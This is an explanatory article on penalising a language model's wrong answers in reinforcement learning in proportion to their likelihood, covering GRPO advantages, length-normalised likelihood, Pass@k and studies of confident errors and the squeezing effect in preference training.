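# Penalising a language model's wrong answers in proportion to its own likelihood of giving them

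## How models are trained on wrong answers, and how their confidence is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text that people wrote. Many then train it further on its own attempts at questions with checkable answers, such as maths and programming problems. The model tries each question several times, a program marks each attempt, and training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

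The usual algorithms penalise every wrong answer to a question equally, whether the model would give it nine times in ten or once in a thousand. Some newer methods increase the penalty with the model's likelihood of giving the wrong answer, on the view that confident errors are more systematic and more harmful. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) derives one such penalty, LENS, from maximum likelihood estimation, a standard way of fitting a statistical model to data. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another, ACE, which is largest for wrong answers that have become more likely since training began.

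### From a question to an update

Given a question and the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it produces an end marker. During training, tokens are sampled at random according to their probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is picked about three times in ten. This lets attempts at the same question differ, whereas always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) would make them identical. One complete answer sampled this way, including any written reasoning, is called a rollout.

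The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its token probabilities, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, set out for text in general:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the question, y is a rollout of T tokens, and π is the model, which this literature calls the policy.

A verifier then marks the rollout. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs tests on the code. The reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model, explains that a programmatic check avoids the need to train a separate reward model, whose noise could overwhelm the training signal. But a verifier that checks only final answers gives 0 to a sound argument with an arithmetic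 slip in the last line, and 1 to a muddled argument that happens to reach the right number.

The aim of training is to maximise the expected reward J, and the policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters:

∇J = E[ r · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that most quickly raises the log-likelihood of rollout y. The update multiplies that direction by the reward, and E averages the result over questions and sampled rollouts.

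As written, this formula contains no penalty. A wrong rollout has r = 0 and contributes nothing, so its likelihood falls only because right rollouts become more likely and probabilities must add up to one. The penalty appears when the algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the average reward on that question. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) goes through the algebra. ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own rollouts, so subtracting a baseline that depends only on the question doesn't change the expected update, but it can make the estimate of that update much less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

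### One advantage for all the wrong answers

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from a second neural network of about the same size as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since become a common default. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same question and compares them with one another:

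Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The table gives the advantages in a group of four rollouts for each possible number of right answers. The standard deviation is computed by dividing by G, as Xu and colleagues define it.

| Right answers out of 4 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each right rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
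|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

When one of four rollouts is right, each of the three wrong ones gets −0.58. One of them may be a mistake the model makes often and another a rare one, but they get the same penalty because the formula uses only rewards, and their rewards are equal. The penalty does vary between questions. On a question the model mostly solves, with three of four rollouts right, the wrong one gets −1.73, a penalty three times as large.

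Mishra and colleagues stress that every token of a wrong rollout also receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the faulty step or to ten correct lines before it. LENS and ACE change the single number assigned to a rollout but still apply it equally to all the rollout's tokens.

The bottom row of the table is a negative group, a set of rollouts for one question that are all wrong. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The group takes as much computing time as any other, but the model learns nothing from it. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with sixteen rollouts per question, nearly 45% of groups were negative early in training and about 35% were at the end. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, filters out groups that are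 all right or all wrong, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes.

### Likelihood and length

An algorithm that penalises likely errors more must measure how likely each error was. The obvious candidate is the sequence likelihood, the product π(y | x) above. A three-token answer with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a sequence likelihood of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

Suppose a rollout has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95. The model was nearly sure at every step, yet the sequence likelihood is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035. Each token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so it shrinks roughly exponentially with length. Modest differences in length can then outweigh real differences in confidence. A rollout of 100 tokens at 0.92 has a sequence likelihood of about 0.00024, roughly seven times higher, even though the model was less sure of each token. A penalty proportional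 to the raw sequence likelihood would therefore mostly penalise wrong answers for being short.

The standard remedy is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here called the normalised likelihood:

π̄(y | x) = π(y | x)^(1/T)

The three-token answer now scores 0.71 and the 200-token rollout 0.95, which matches the intuition that the model was more confident in the rollout. The logarithm of the normalised likelihood is the average log-probability per token. The reciprocal of the normalised likelihood is the perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

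*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls length normalisation an ad hoc solution, and normalising does lose information. The normalised likelihoods of all possible answers don't add up to one, so 0.95 can't be read as a 95% probability. Averaging can also hide a low probability at the token that matters most. If a rollout has 199 tokens with probability 1 and one token, where the argument goes wrong, with probability 0.01, the model would produce it once in a hundred attempts, but its normalised likelihood is 0.977.

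Both numbers also describe one particular string of tokens, including the reasoning. A model can reach the same wrong answer through thousands of different lines of reasoning, each improbable, so a low sequence likelihood does not show that the final answer is rare.

### The general form of a weighted penalty

With a measure of likelihood in hand, the methods share a simple form:

penalty = base penalty × w(likelihood)

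In GRPO, the base penalty is the size of the negative advantage that the wrong rollouts share. A weight w multiplies this penalty, and it is constant for a uniform penalty but increases with the rollout's likelihood for a likelihood-weighted one. As a made-up example, let the base penalty be 0.58 and w be one plus the normalised likelihood. A wrong rollout with normalised likelihood 0.95 then gets a penalty of 1.13, and one with 0.71 gets 0.99. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of several training methods in one common form, with a "gradient coefficient" that sets how strongly training reinforces or penalises a piece of data. In that form, w changes the gradient coefficient.

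In a negative group, where every sampled answer is wrong, every GRPO advantage is zero. ACE multiplies the advantage by a weight, so it still gets no training signal from these groups. LENS does get one, because it adjusts the rewards before GRPO subtracts the group mean.

### Three things that "confidence" can mean

The measures so far are absolute: they describe how likely the current model is to produce an answer, whatever its history. ACE uses the confidence shift, which compares the current model with a reference model, a frozen copy usually taken from before the current training stage:

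c = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

In practice Xu and colleagues divide this by the number of tokens, which makes it the log of the ratio between the two normalised likelihoods.

Absolute likelihood and confidence shift can rank the same errors in opposite orders. Suppose one wrong answer has a normalised likelihood of 0.90 under both the current model and the reference model, and another has 0.60 under the current model and 0.30 under the reference. The shift is 0 for the first answer and log 2, about 0.69, for the second. A weight based on absolute likelihood penalises the error that was already likely under the reference model more, while a weight based on the shift penalises the error that training has encouraged more. LENS and ACE differ on which of these errors deserves the larger penalty, and calling both methods "confidence-weighted" obscures that difference.

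A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". Users see this stated confidence, which can differ from the model's token probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the two signals are not interchangeable, since a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. In the tests in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence computed from token probabilities for the same answers. LENS and ACE act on token probabilities, so neither gives a direct reason to expect better-calibrated statements.

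Even the token measure depends on the prompt that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and computed their normalised likelihood after different prompts. The average was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Training mostly avoids this problem because the algorithm scores each rollout after the prompt that generated it. The problem matters when comparing likelihoods across studies or applying a threshold for "confident" from one set-up to another.

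### Pass@k

Much of the case for weighted penalties rests on a measure called Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. For a question that the model solves with probability q per attempt,

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

and a benchmark score is the average over questions. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy under sampling. To estimate Pass@k from n ≥ k samples of which c are right, researchers compute the share of k-sized subsets that contain a right answer, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that this estimate is unbiased. With 2 right answers in 16 samples, it puts Pass@4 at 0.45.

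A large k gives great weight to questions that the model solves, but only rarely. For example, suppose a benchmark has one easy and one hard question. Model A solves the easy one in 80% of attempts and never solves the hard one. Model B solves the easy one in 70% of attempts and the hard one in 5%. At k = 1, model A scores higher, with 0.40 against 0.375. At k = 16, both models are almost certain to solve the easy question, and model B scores higher, with 0.78 against 0.50.

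Weakening a dominant wrong answer frees probability for other answers, and on a hard question a little of that may reach a right one. Even a small increase in the success rate can raise Pass@k a lot. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) gives a Pass@256 of 0.025 for a question with a success rate of 0.0001, and 0.92 for one with a rate of 0.01. That increase adds only one percentage point to Pass@1 on the question, which is easy to miss in a benchmark average, and losses on easier questions could cancel it.

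Ordinary RLVR seems to do the opposite. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solve more problems than their base models at k = 1 but fewer at large k. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses could inflate such scores, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of 25.

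Researchers disagree about how general this is. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training lets models solve some problems they previously couldn't, but that they also lose the ability to solve others, which offsets the gain. Yang re-examined nine public models at their usual length limits and found a statistically supported crossover in only one, where the support was narrow before correction for multiple tests. Length limits distort the comparison because base models ramble and run out of tokens more often. With a generous limit and fresh problems, two small models showed a real crossover, while two larger ones showed no statistically supported loss.

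Where the loss was real, it came from a small minority of questions. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other 0 times. About 2% to 3% of the questions that the base model could solve fell to zero like this. On each of these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, often the one the base model had already given most, rather than running out of space or making formatting errors.

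## What confident errors reveal about a model

Researchers who favour likelihood-weighted penalties argue that confident errors are more systematic than hesitant ones. A systematic error has a stable cause, so it recurs. The argument combines three claims: confident errors recur when the model answers the same question again, they recur when the question is reworded or replaced with a related one, and training can correct their causes.

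Studies of short factual questions support the claim about resampling well, but that claim gives the least support for a heavier penalty. An error can appear in every sample and still be unrelated to the model's other errors, and penalising it then corrects only one answer to one question. The case for a heavier penalty depends on the error recurring on other questions and having a correctable cause, and there is much less evidence for either.

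### Recurrence when the model answers again

A wrong answer with a sequence likelihood of 0.9 appears in about nine of ten samples, whatever its cause, so the claim that confident errors recur under resampling is partly true by definition. Normalised likelihood predicts recurrence less well as answers get longer. A three-token answer with a normalised likelihood of 0.95 has a sequence likelihood of 0.86 and will recur often, whereas a 200-token rollout with the same score will almost never recur word for word. A high recurrence rate for short answers therefore mostly confirms the likelihood measurement, but only experiments can show whether long reasoning keeps reaching the same wrong final answer.

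Errors that recur in every sample are common, and larger models don't make fewer of them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repetition easier because temperatures below 1 favour likely tokens. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples fell sharply with size, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

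Self-consistent errors also escape a common check for mistakes, which is to sample several answers and look for disagreement. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. It groups answers that mean the same, estimates a probability p for each group, and computes −Σ p log p. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. Researchers judge such a score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

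Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy detected varying errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54. Much of that drop follows from the definition, since an error that never varies has almost no entropy. The result for token probabilities is more informative. They separated right answers from varying errors with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.86, but from self-consistent errors with AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.63. Self-consistent errors thus have likelihoods close to those of right answers, so a likelihood-weighted penalty would fall on them heavily.

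A smaller test found the same pattern in newer models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and kept 99 after checking the reference answers. All three extra samples supported the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Those counts are too small to give a reliable rate.

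Their check of the answers matters at least as much for training. Of the 14 DeepSeek answers that automatic matching had marked wrong, four were right and one was disputable. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was correct. A training algorithm can't distinguish a right answer that the verifier rejects from a confident error, so a likelihood-weighted penalty would be heaviest for these right answers.

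### Recurrence when the wording changes

A direct test of the second claim would sort a model's errors by confidence, reword each question, and count how many errors in each group persist. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They added a preamble to questions that a model answered correctly every time when asked plainly. One preamble imitated a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students called Alice and Bob taking a hard test, and included deliberate typing errors. Each preamble made the models get some of the questions wrong.

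The researchers counted an error as certain if its score passed the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. They used three scores: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain. They then measured the overlap between the certain errors under the two preambles, dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, with first-token probability as the score, the overlap was 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy, the overlap was 17%, compared with 3% for random sets.

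Simhi and colleagues conclude that confident errors are more than noise. The comparison shows that a model tends to be confident about the same errors under both preambles, but it doesn't show that confident errors are more likely than hesitant ones to recur when the preamble changes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors under each preamble and 460 of them fall on the same questions, an overlap of 460/1,540, or 30%. Suppose also that 200 errors under each preamble are confident, and that confidence depends only on the question, so that 92 of the shared errors are confident both times. The confident errors then overlap by 92/308, also 30%, while random sets of 200 errors would overlap by about 5%. Yet confident and hesitant errors recur at the same rate, 46%. The real data are consistent with equal rates, since the overlap between all errors was 30% to 50%.

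Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, compared confident errors with confident right answers. "Stable miscalibration" is the idea that a model can settle so firmly on a wrong answer that small disturbances don't change it. Okutomi asked GPT-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions and picked 40 that it got wrong and 40 that it got right, all with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Okutomi then ran the same questions through three open models, adding small random noise to their input 40 times per question, and measured how far their internal state moved.

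The state moved by almost the same amount on the questions that GPT-4.1-mini got wrong as on those it got right. If confident errors were fragile, it should have moved more on the wrong ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 17.1 for the errors and 16.8 for the right answers, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero in all three models. Rewriting 12 questions of each kind gave a similar result in two models. The test is indirect, because the open models may not have made GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes. It also left out hesitant errors, so it can't show that confident errors are more stable than hesitant ones.

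### The Alignment Paradox

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of confident errors, suggests that many of them come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It compared five base models, trained only to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Each model used greedy decoding to answer 12,509 factual questions from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. The study counted an error as confident if its normalised likelihood was at least 0.95.

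| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, instruction-tuned | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Share of confident answers that were wrong, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

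There were 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after instruction tuning. The tuned models were more confident in general, but they gave only 1.7 to 3.6 times as many confident right answers, so their confident answers were far more likely to be wrong. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as false.

The exact counts may be unreliable. A breakdown by dataset in the same paper gives 924 confident errors for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B instead of 1,768. The breakdown and the main table also differ on whether instruction tuning made the models more or less accurate. Both sets of figures show at least a tenfold rise in confident errors for every model they cover.

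Part of the rise comes from the chat format in which instruction-tuned models normally receive questions, with markers around the user's turn. Huang and colleagues counted 18 confident errors from LLaMA-3-8B as a base model. After instruction tuning, it made 637 when questions were in the chat format and 108 when they were not. For Mistral-7B the counts were 63, 1,630 and 864. Removing the chat format therefore undid 85% of the rise in LLaMA-3-8B and about half of it in Mistral-7B, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of the rise to changes in the model's weights.

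They also counted confident errors at each training stage of the openly documented Tülu 3 models, which start from LLaMA-3.1-8B. The base model made 63. The number rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, to 621 after direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and to 852 after RLVR.

#### Resampling and the late layers

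To see whether confident errors were flukes, the researchers drew ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. The instruction-tuned models kept giving the same wrong name in 68.4% of cases. Across 1,000 errors examined more closely, the rate for Mistral-7B fell from 68% at that temperature to 44% at a temperature of 1.0. The lower figure is about what would be expected from the definition alone, since a three-token answer with a normalised likelihood of 0.975 has a 47% chance of appearing ten times in a row at a temperature of 1.0.

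When a model's samples vary so little, disagreement between them no longer helps identify wrong answers. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones.

Huang and colleagues then looked for where in the model the confidence forms. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Mistral-7B) and normally computes token scores only from the last layer's output. The logit lens technique applies this scoring step to earlier layers too, showing which token would score highest at each layer. The two leading tokens had nearly equal scores through about the first 85% of the layers. The gap then grew to more than 4 points in the last few layers. A 4-point gap makes the leading token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up.

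Confident right answers showed the same late jump, so the jump doesn't distinguish them from errors. The rank of the right answer did differ, and when the model was confidently wrong, the right answer's first token ranked below 50th in over 35% of cases. Even so, simple classifiers that read the middle layers of Mistral-7B separated confident right answers from confident errors with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81. These layers therefore contain some information about the model's mistakes that is mostly lost in its output probabilities, and further training might be able to use it.

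Most of the wrong answers in the sample of 500 were of two kinds. In 44%, the model named something closely related in the same field, such as Ian Fleming as the author of John le Carré's *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. In another 32%, it named something better known, such as Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan. This indirectly supports the idea that confident errors recur on related questions, since a general tendency to choose the strongest association would cause mistakes on many of them. But the same tendency often gives the right answer, and the researchers did not sort hesitant errors the same way for comparison.

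#### A limit on how far training widens the gap

The remedy in the study changes DPO. For each pair of answers, let Δ be the confidence shift of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β · Δ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β is a constant. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always pushes the two answers further apart, though ever more weakly. It does so even for a question on which the model has no relevant knowledge. Huang and colleagues put a ceiling M on the margin:

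loss = −log σ( min(β · Δ, M) ), with M = 3.8 × exp(−H / log |V|)

H is the entropy of the reference model's probabilities for the first token of the answer, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. When β · Δ passes M, the pair stops changing the model. M is 3.8 if the reference model gives one first token all the probability, and falls to 1.4 if it gives every token the same probability. Training therefore raises the model's confidence less where the reference model had little confidence.

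Mistral-7B made 1,615 confident errors before this training. After one pass through the training data, it made 1,591 with the ceiling and 1,630 without it, a reduction of 2.4%. After eight passes, it made 1,559 with the ceiling and 2,409 without it, a reduction of 35.3%, and accuracy was 47.6% with the ceiling and 43.8% without. Most of that difference in confident errors arose because eight passes of ordinary DPO increased them. The model trained with the ceiling made only 3.5% fewer than it had before training.

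The remedy thus prevents many new confident errors but removes few old ones. It still offers some evidence that the cause is correctable, because changing the training objective affected confident errors on test questions that had almost no overlap with the training pairs. However, the change limited how much confidence training adds, which is different from penalising confident errors more.

### Errors that models share with each other and with students

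If models from different companies make the same mistake, the cause is probably something they share, such as training text or a misleading question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors match more often when the models are accurate or share a developer or architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

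Some of this agreement comes from the question format. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models were all wrong on 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no items about writing systems. Models that get a yes-or-no item wrong must give the same wrong answer, and multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong options.

When models write their own answers, they share far fewer errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that two models could both answer when asked plainly but sometimes got wrong after a preamble. The sets of questions that the two models got wrong overlapped by only 9% to 16%. An error that only one model makes can still be systematic for that model, but it is less likely to come from training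 text that the models share.

Some mistakes also match those of people. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each answered by at least 50 students. When a model chose one of the three wrong letters, it chose the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time, and small models did so almost as often as large ones.

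The match weakened when the researchers scored the text of each option by the logarithm of its normalised likelihood. The models' wrong choices then matched the students' most common wrong answer only 39% to 44% of the time, not far above the third expected from random choice among the wrong options. So the link to human misconceptions is weaker under the measure closest to the one used in weighted penalties. Even the stronger link has two possible explanations. Models may have learned the misconceptions from human-written text, or a well-designed wrong option may look plausible to anyone who doesn't know the answer.

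### What causes confident errors, and what a heavier penalty would do

Researchers could test directly for a correctable cause by training two copies of a model, penalising confident errors in one and an equal number of hesitant errors in the other, and comparing the copies on new questions. None of the studies above ran that experiment, but they provide evidence for three possible causes. A heavier penalty would have a different effect in each case.

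#### Missing knowledge

A model may lack the fact it needs and instead give the answer it most strongly associates with the question. Huang and colleagues report that when instruction-tuned models were confidently wrong on PopQA, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen3-8B. Penalising the top answer in such a case would mostly raise the probability of other wrong answers, because a penalty can't supply the missing fact. It would be most useful for the model to learn to say "I don't know", but a verifier that rewards only right answers scores that no higher than a wrong guess.

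Sometimes the prompt leaves out information the model needs. A contract may use "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an attached list, and a model that sees a single clause cannot know this. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested models on multiple-choice questions of this kind. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions about made-up business vocabularies wrong. On 93 of the 229 (41%), it chose the same wrong option in all ten further samples at a temperature of 1.0. Familiar words with a special meaning caused more errors than invented words (44% against 25%), which suggests that the model falls back on the usual meaning.

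Adding the source's definition to the prompt fixed 209 of the 229 errors and made 6 right answers wrong. Adding a definition that the model wrote from its own prior knowledge fixed 86 errors and made 79 right answers wrong. The first result is the closest the evidence here comes to showing that repeated errors share a cause, since one kind of change removed nine-tenths of them. But that cause was a definition missing from the prompt. A heavy penalty on these answers would discourage the model from using a word's usual meaning, which is right in most other texts.

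The result was weaker for real contracts, where definitions fixed 163 of 320 errors but made 83 right answers wrong. Language models had also drafted the answer keys. Two other models checked 20 questions from each set, and both agreed with the key on 18 for the made-up vocabularies and 13 for the contracts.

Missing information can't explain every confident error. When Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the relevant evidence for questions it had answered confidently but incorrectly, it still got about a third of them wrong.

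#### Misconceptions and misleading associations

A model may also have learned a falsehood from its training text, or an association strong enough to override the truth. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data are one cause of self-consistent errors, but they did not test this. In these cases, the right answer often still ranks high among the model's predictions. When models were confidently wrong on TriviaQA, which covers better-known subjects than PopQA, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen3-8B.

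In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested whether a model that answered wrongly could still be steered to the right answer. They separated questions that a model never got right in six attempts from questions that it always got right when asked plainly but got wrong after a preamble. They then shifted the model's internal state by a fixed vector pointing from its average state on wrong answers towards its average state on right ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it never got right.

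A classifier trained to detect errors under one preamble worked almost as well under the others, which suggests a common mechanism. But neither experiment separated confident from hesitant errors, and the added vector left most errors uncorrected.

A heavier penalty looks most promising for this kind of error. If the model can already produce the right answer but gives a false one instead, making the false answer less likely may lead it to give the right one. But the benefit may not extend beyond the question used in training. Making the model less likely to name Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan won't necessarily weaken its general tendency to name a region's largest city as its capital.

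#### Confidence added by post-training

The third possible cause is the later training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, instruction-tuned models were confidently wrong on many questions where base models had spread their probability over several answers. If this is the cause, a high likelihood is weak evidence of a deep-rooted mistake, because training has made right and wrong answers alike more likely. A heavier penalty would counteract the added confidence on the errors it is applied to. A ceiling such as the one in the modified DPO would limit how much confidence the later training adds in the first place.

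If this explanation is right, the confidence shift is a better basis for a penalty than absolute likelihood, but it measures only what changed in training after the reference model. In the Tülu 3 series, confident errors rose from 63 to 621 before RLVR began, then to 852 during RLVR. A method that froze its reference model at the start of RLVR would measure only the confidence added during RLVR.

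## What a uniform penalty does to likely and unlikely errors

A uniform penalty already falls more heavily on likely errors, because the model makes them more often. Suppose a model gives wrong answer A 60% of the time, wrong answer B 10% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. If every wrong answer gets a penalty of 1, then over 1,000 rollouts the penalties total about 600 for A and 100 for B, a ratio of 6 to 1. If the penalty is instead proportional to likelihood, each A is penalised by 0.6 and each B by 0.1. Likelihood then affects both how often an answer is penalised and by how much, so the totals are about 360 and 10, a ratio of 36 to 1.

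A uniform penalty therefore already corrects common mistakes more than rare ones, so anyone proposing likelihood-weighted penalties has to explain why likelihood should count a second time.

The 36:1 ratio also holds only for short answers. With long reasoning, the model reaches A through many different rollouts, and the methods usually weight each one by its normalised likelihood. If that likelihood is 0.95 for rollouts ending in A and 0.71 for those ending in B, the weighting raises the ratio only from 6:1 to about 8:1.

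### How penalising an unlikely error can hurt the right answer

One reason to go easier on unlikely errors comes from the softmax function. Treat each answer as a single token with a score z (usually called a logit), which the softmax turns into a probability. Differentiating the log-probability of B gives

∂ log p_B / ∂z_B = 1 − p_B, and ∂ log p_B / ∂z_i = −p_i for every other answer i

Penalising B moves the scores the opposite way. B's score falls by the step size times 1 − p_B, and every other answer's score rises by the step size times that answer's own probability. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 against each wrong answer.

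| | Wrong A | Wrong B | Right C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Change in score when B is penalised | +0.6 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Change in score when A is penalised | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

Penalising B makes the right answer, C, less likely. C's score rises, but A's rises twice as much, and probabilities depend on how scores compare. A gains all the probability that B loses and some of C's. This movement of probability to the top answer is called the squeezing effect. It depends on the update raising the other scores unequally. If training lowered only B's score, the probabilities of A and C would grow by the same factor.

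For a small step of size η against answer k, the log-probability of any other answer i changes by about

η · (p_i + p_k − Σ p_j²)

The sum of the squared probabilities is the chance that two samples agree, which is 0.46 here. When training penalises one answer, another gains probability only if the two answers' probabilities add up to more than this. For C, the total is 0.4 when training penalises B and 0.9 when it penalises A. If the penalised answer's probability is above 0.46, as A's is, every other answer gains.

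The squeeze gets worse as the distribution becomes more concentrated. Suppose A has probability 0.95, the right answer C has 0.049 and B has 0.001. One step penalising B then cuts C's probability to 0.021.

Squeezing is harmful only when the top answer is wrong. If A were the right answer, penalising B would raise A's probability from 0.60 to 0.71. The model also rarely samples the unlikely errors whose penalties cause squeezing. In the three-answer example with small steps, the average loss to C from penalising B cancels only about 2% of the average gain from penalising A. Squeezing is a more serious problem when training keeps penalising answers that the model would hardly ever give.

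### Evidence from preference training

DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, often does this. The pairs usually come from a fixed dataset, so a rejected answer may be very unlikely from the start, and it becomes less likely as training goes on. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named the squeezing effect and used it to explain why even the preferred answers become less likely when DPO runs for too long.

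*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops this work, sets out the theory for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. In this model, a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised answer and raises that of the most likely alternative. Among the remaining answers, likely ones tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger when the distribution is concentrated or the penalised answer is unlikely.

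A DPO update also raises the preferred answer. If both changes apply at the same point in the text with equal force, the terms that move all the other scores cancel, which removes the squeeze. But the two answers share a context only until their first different token. After that, the model is predicting from two different texts, and the updates no longer offset each other.

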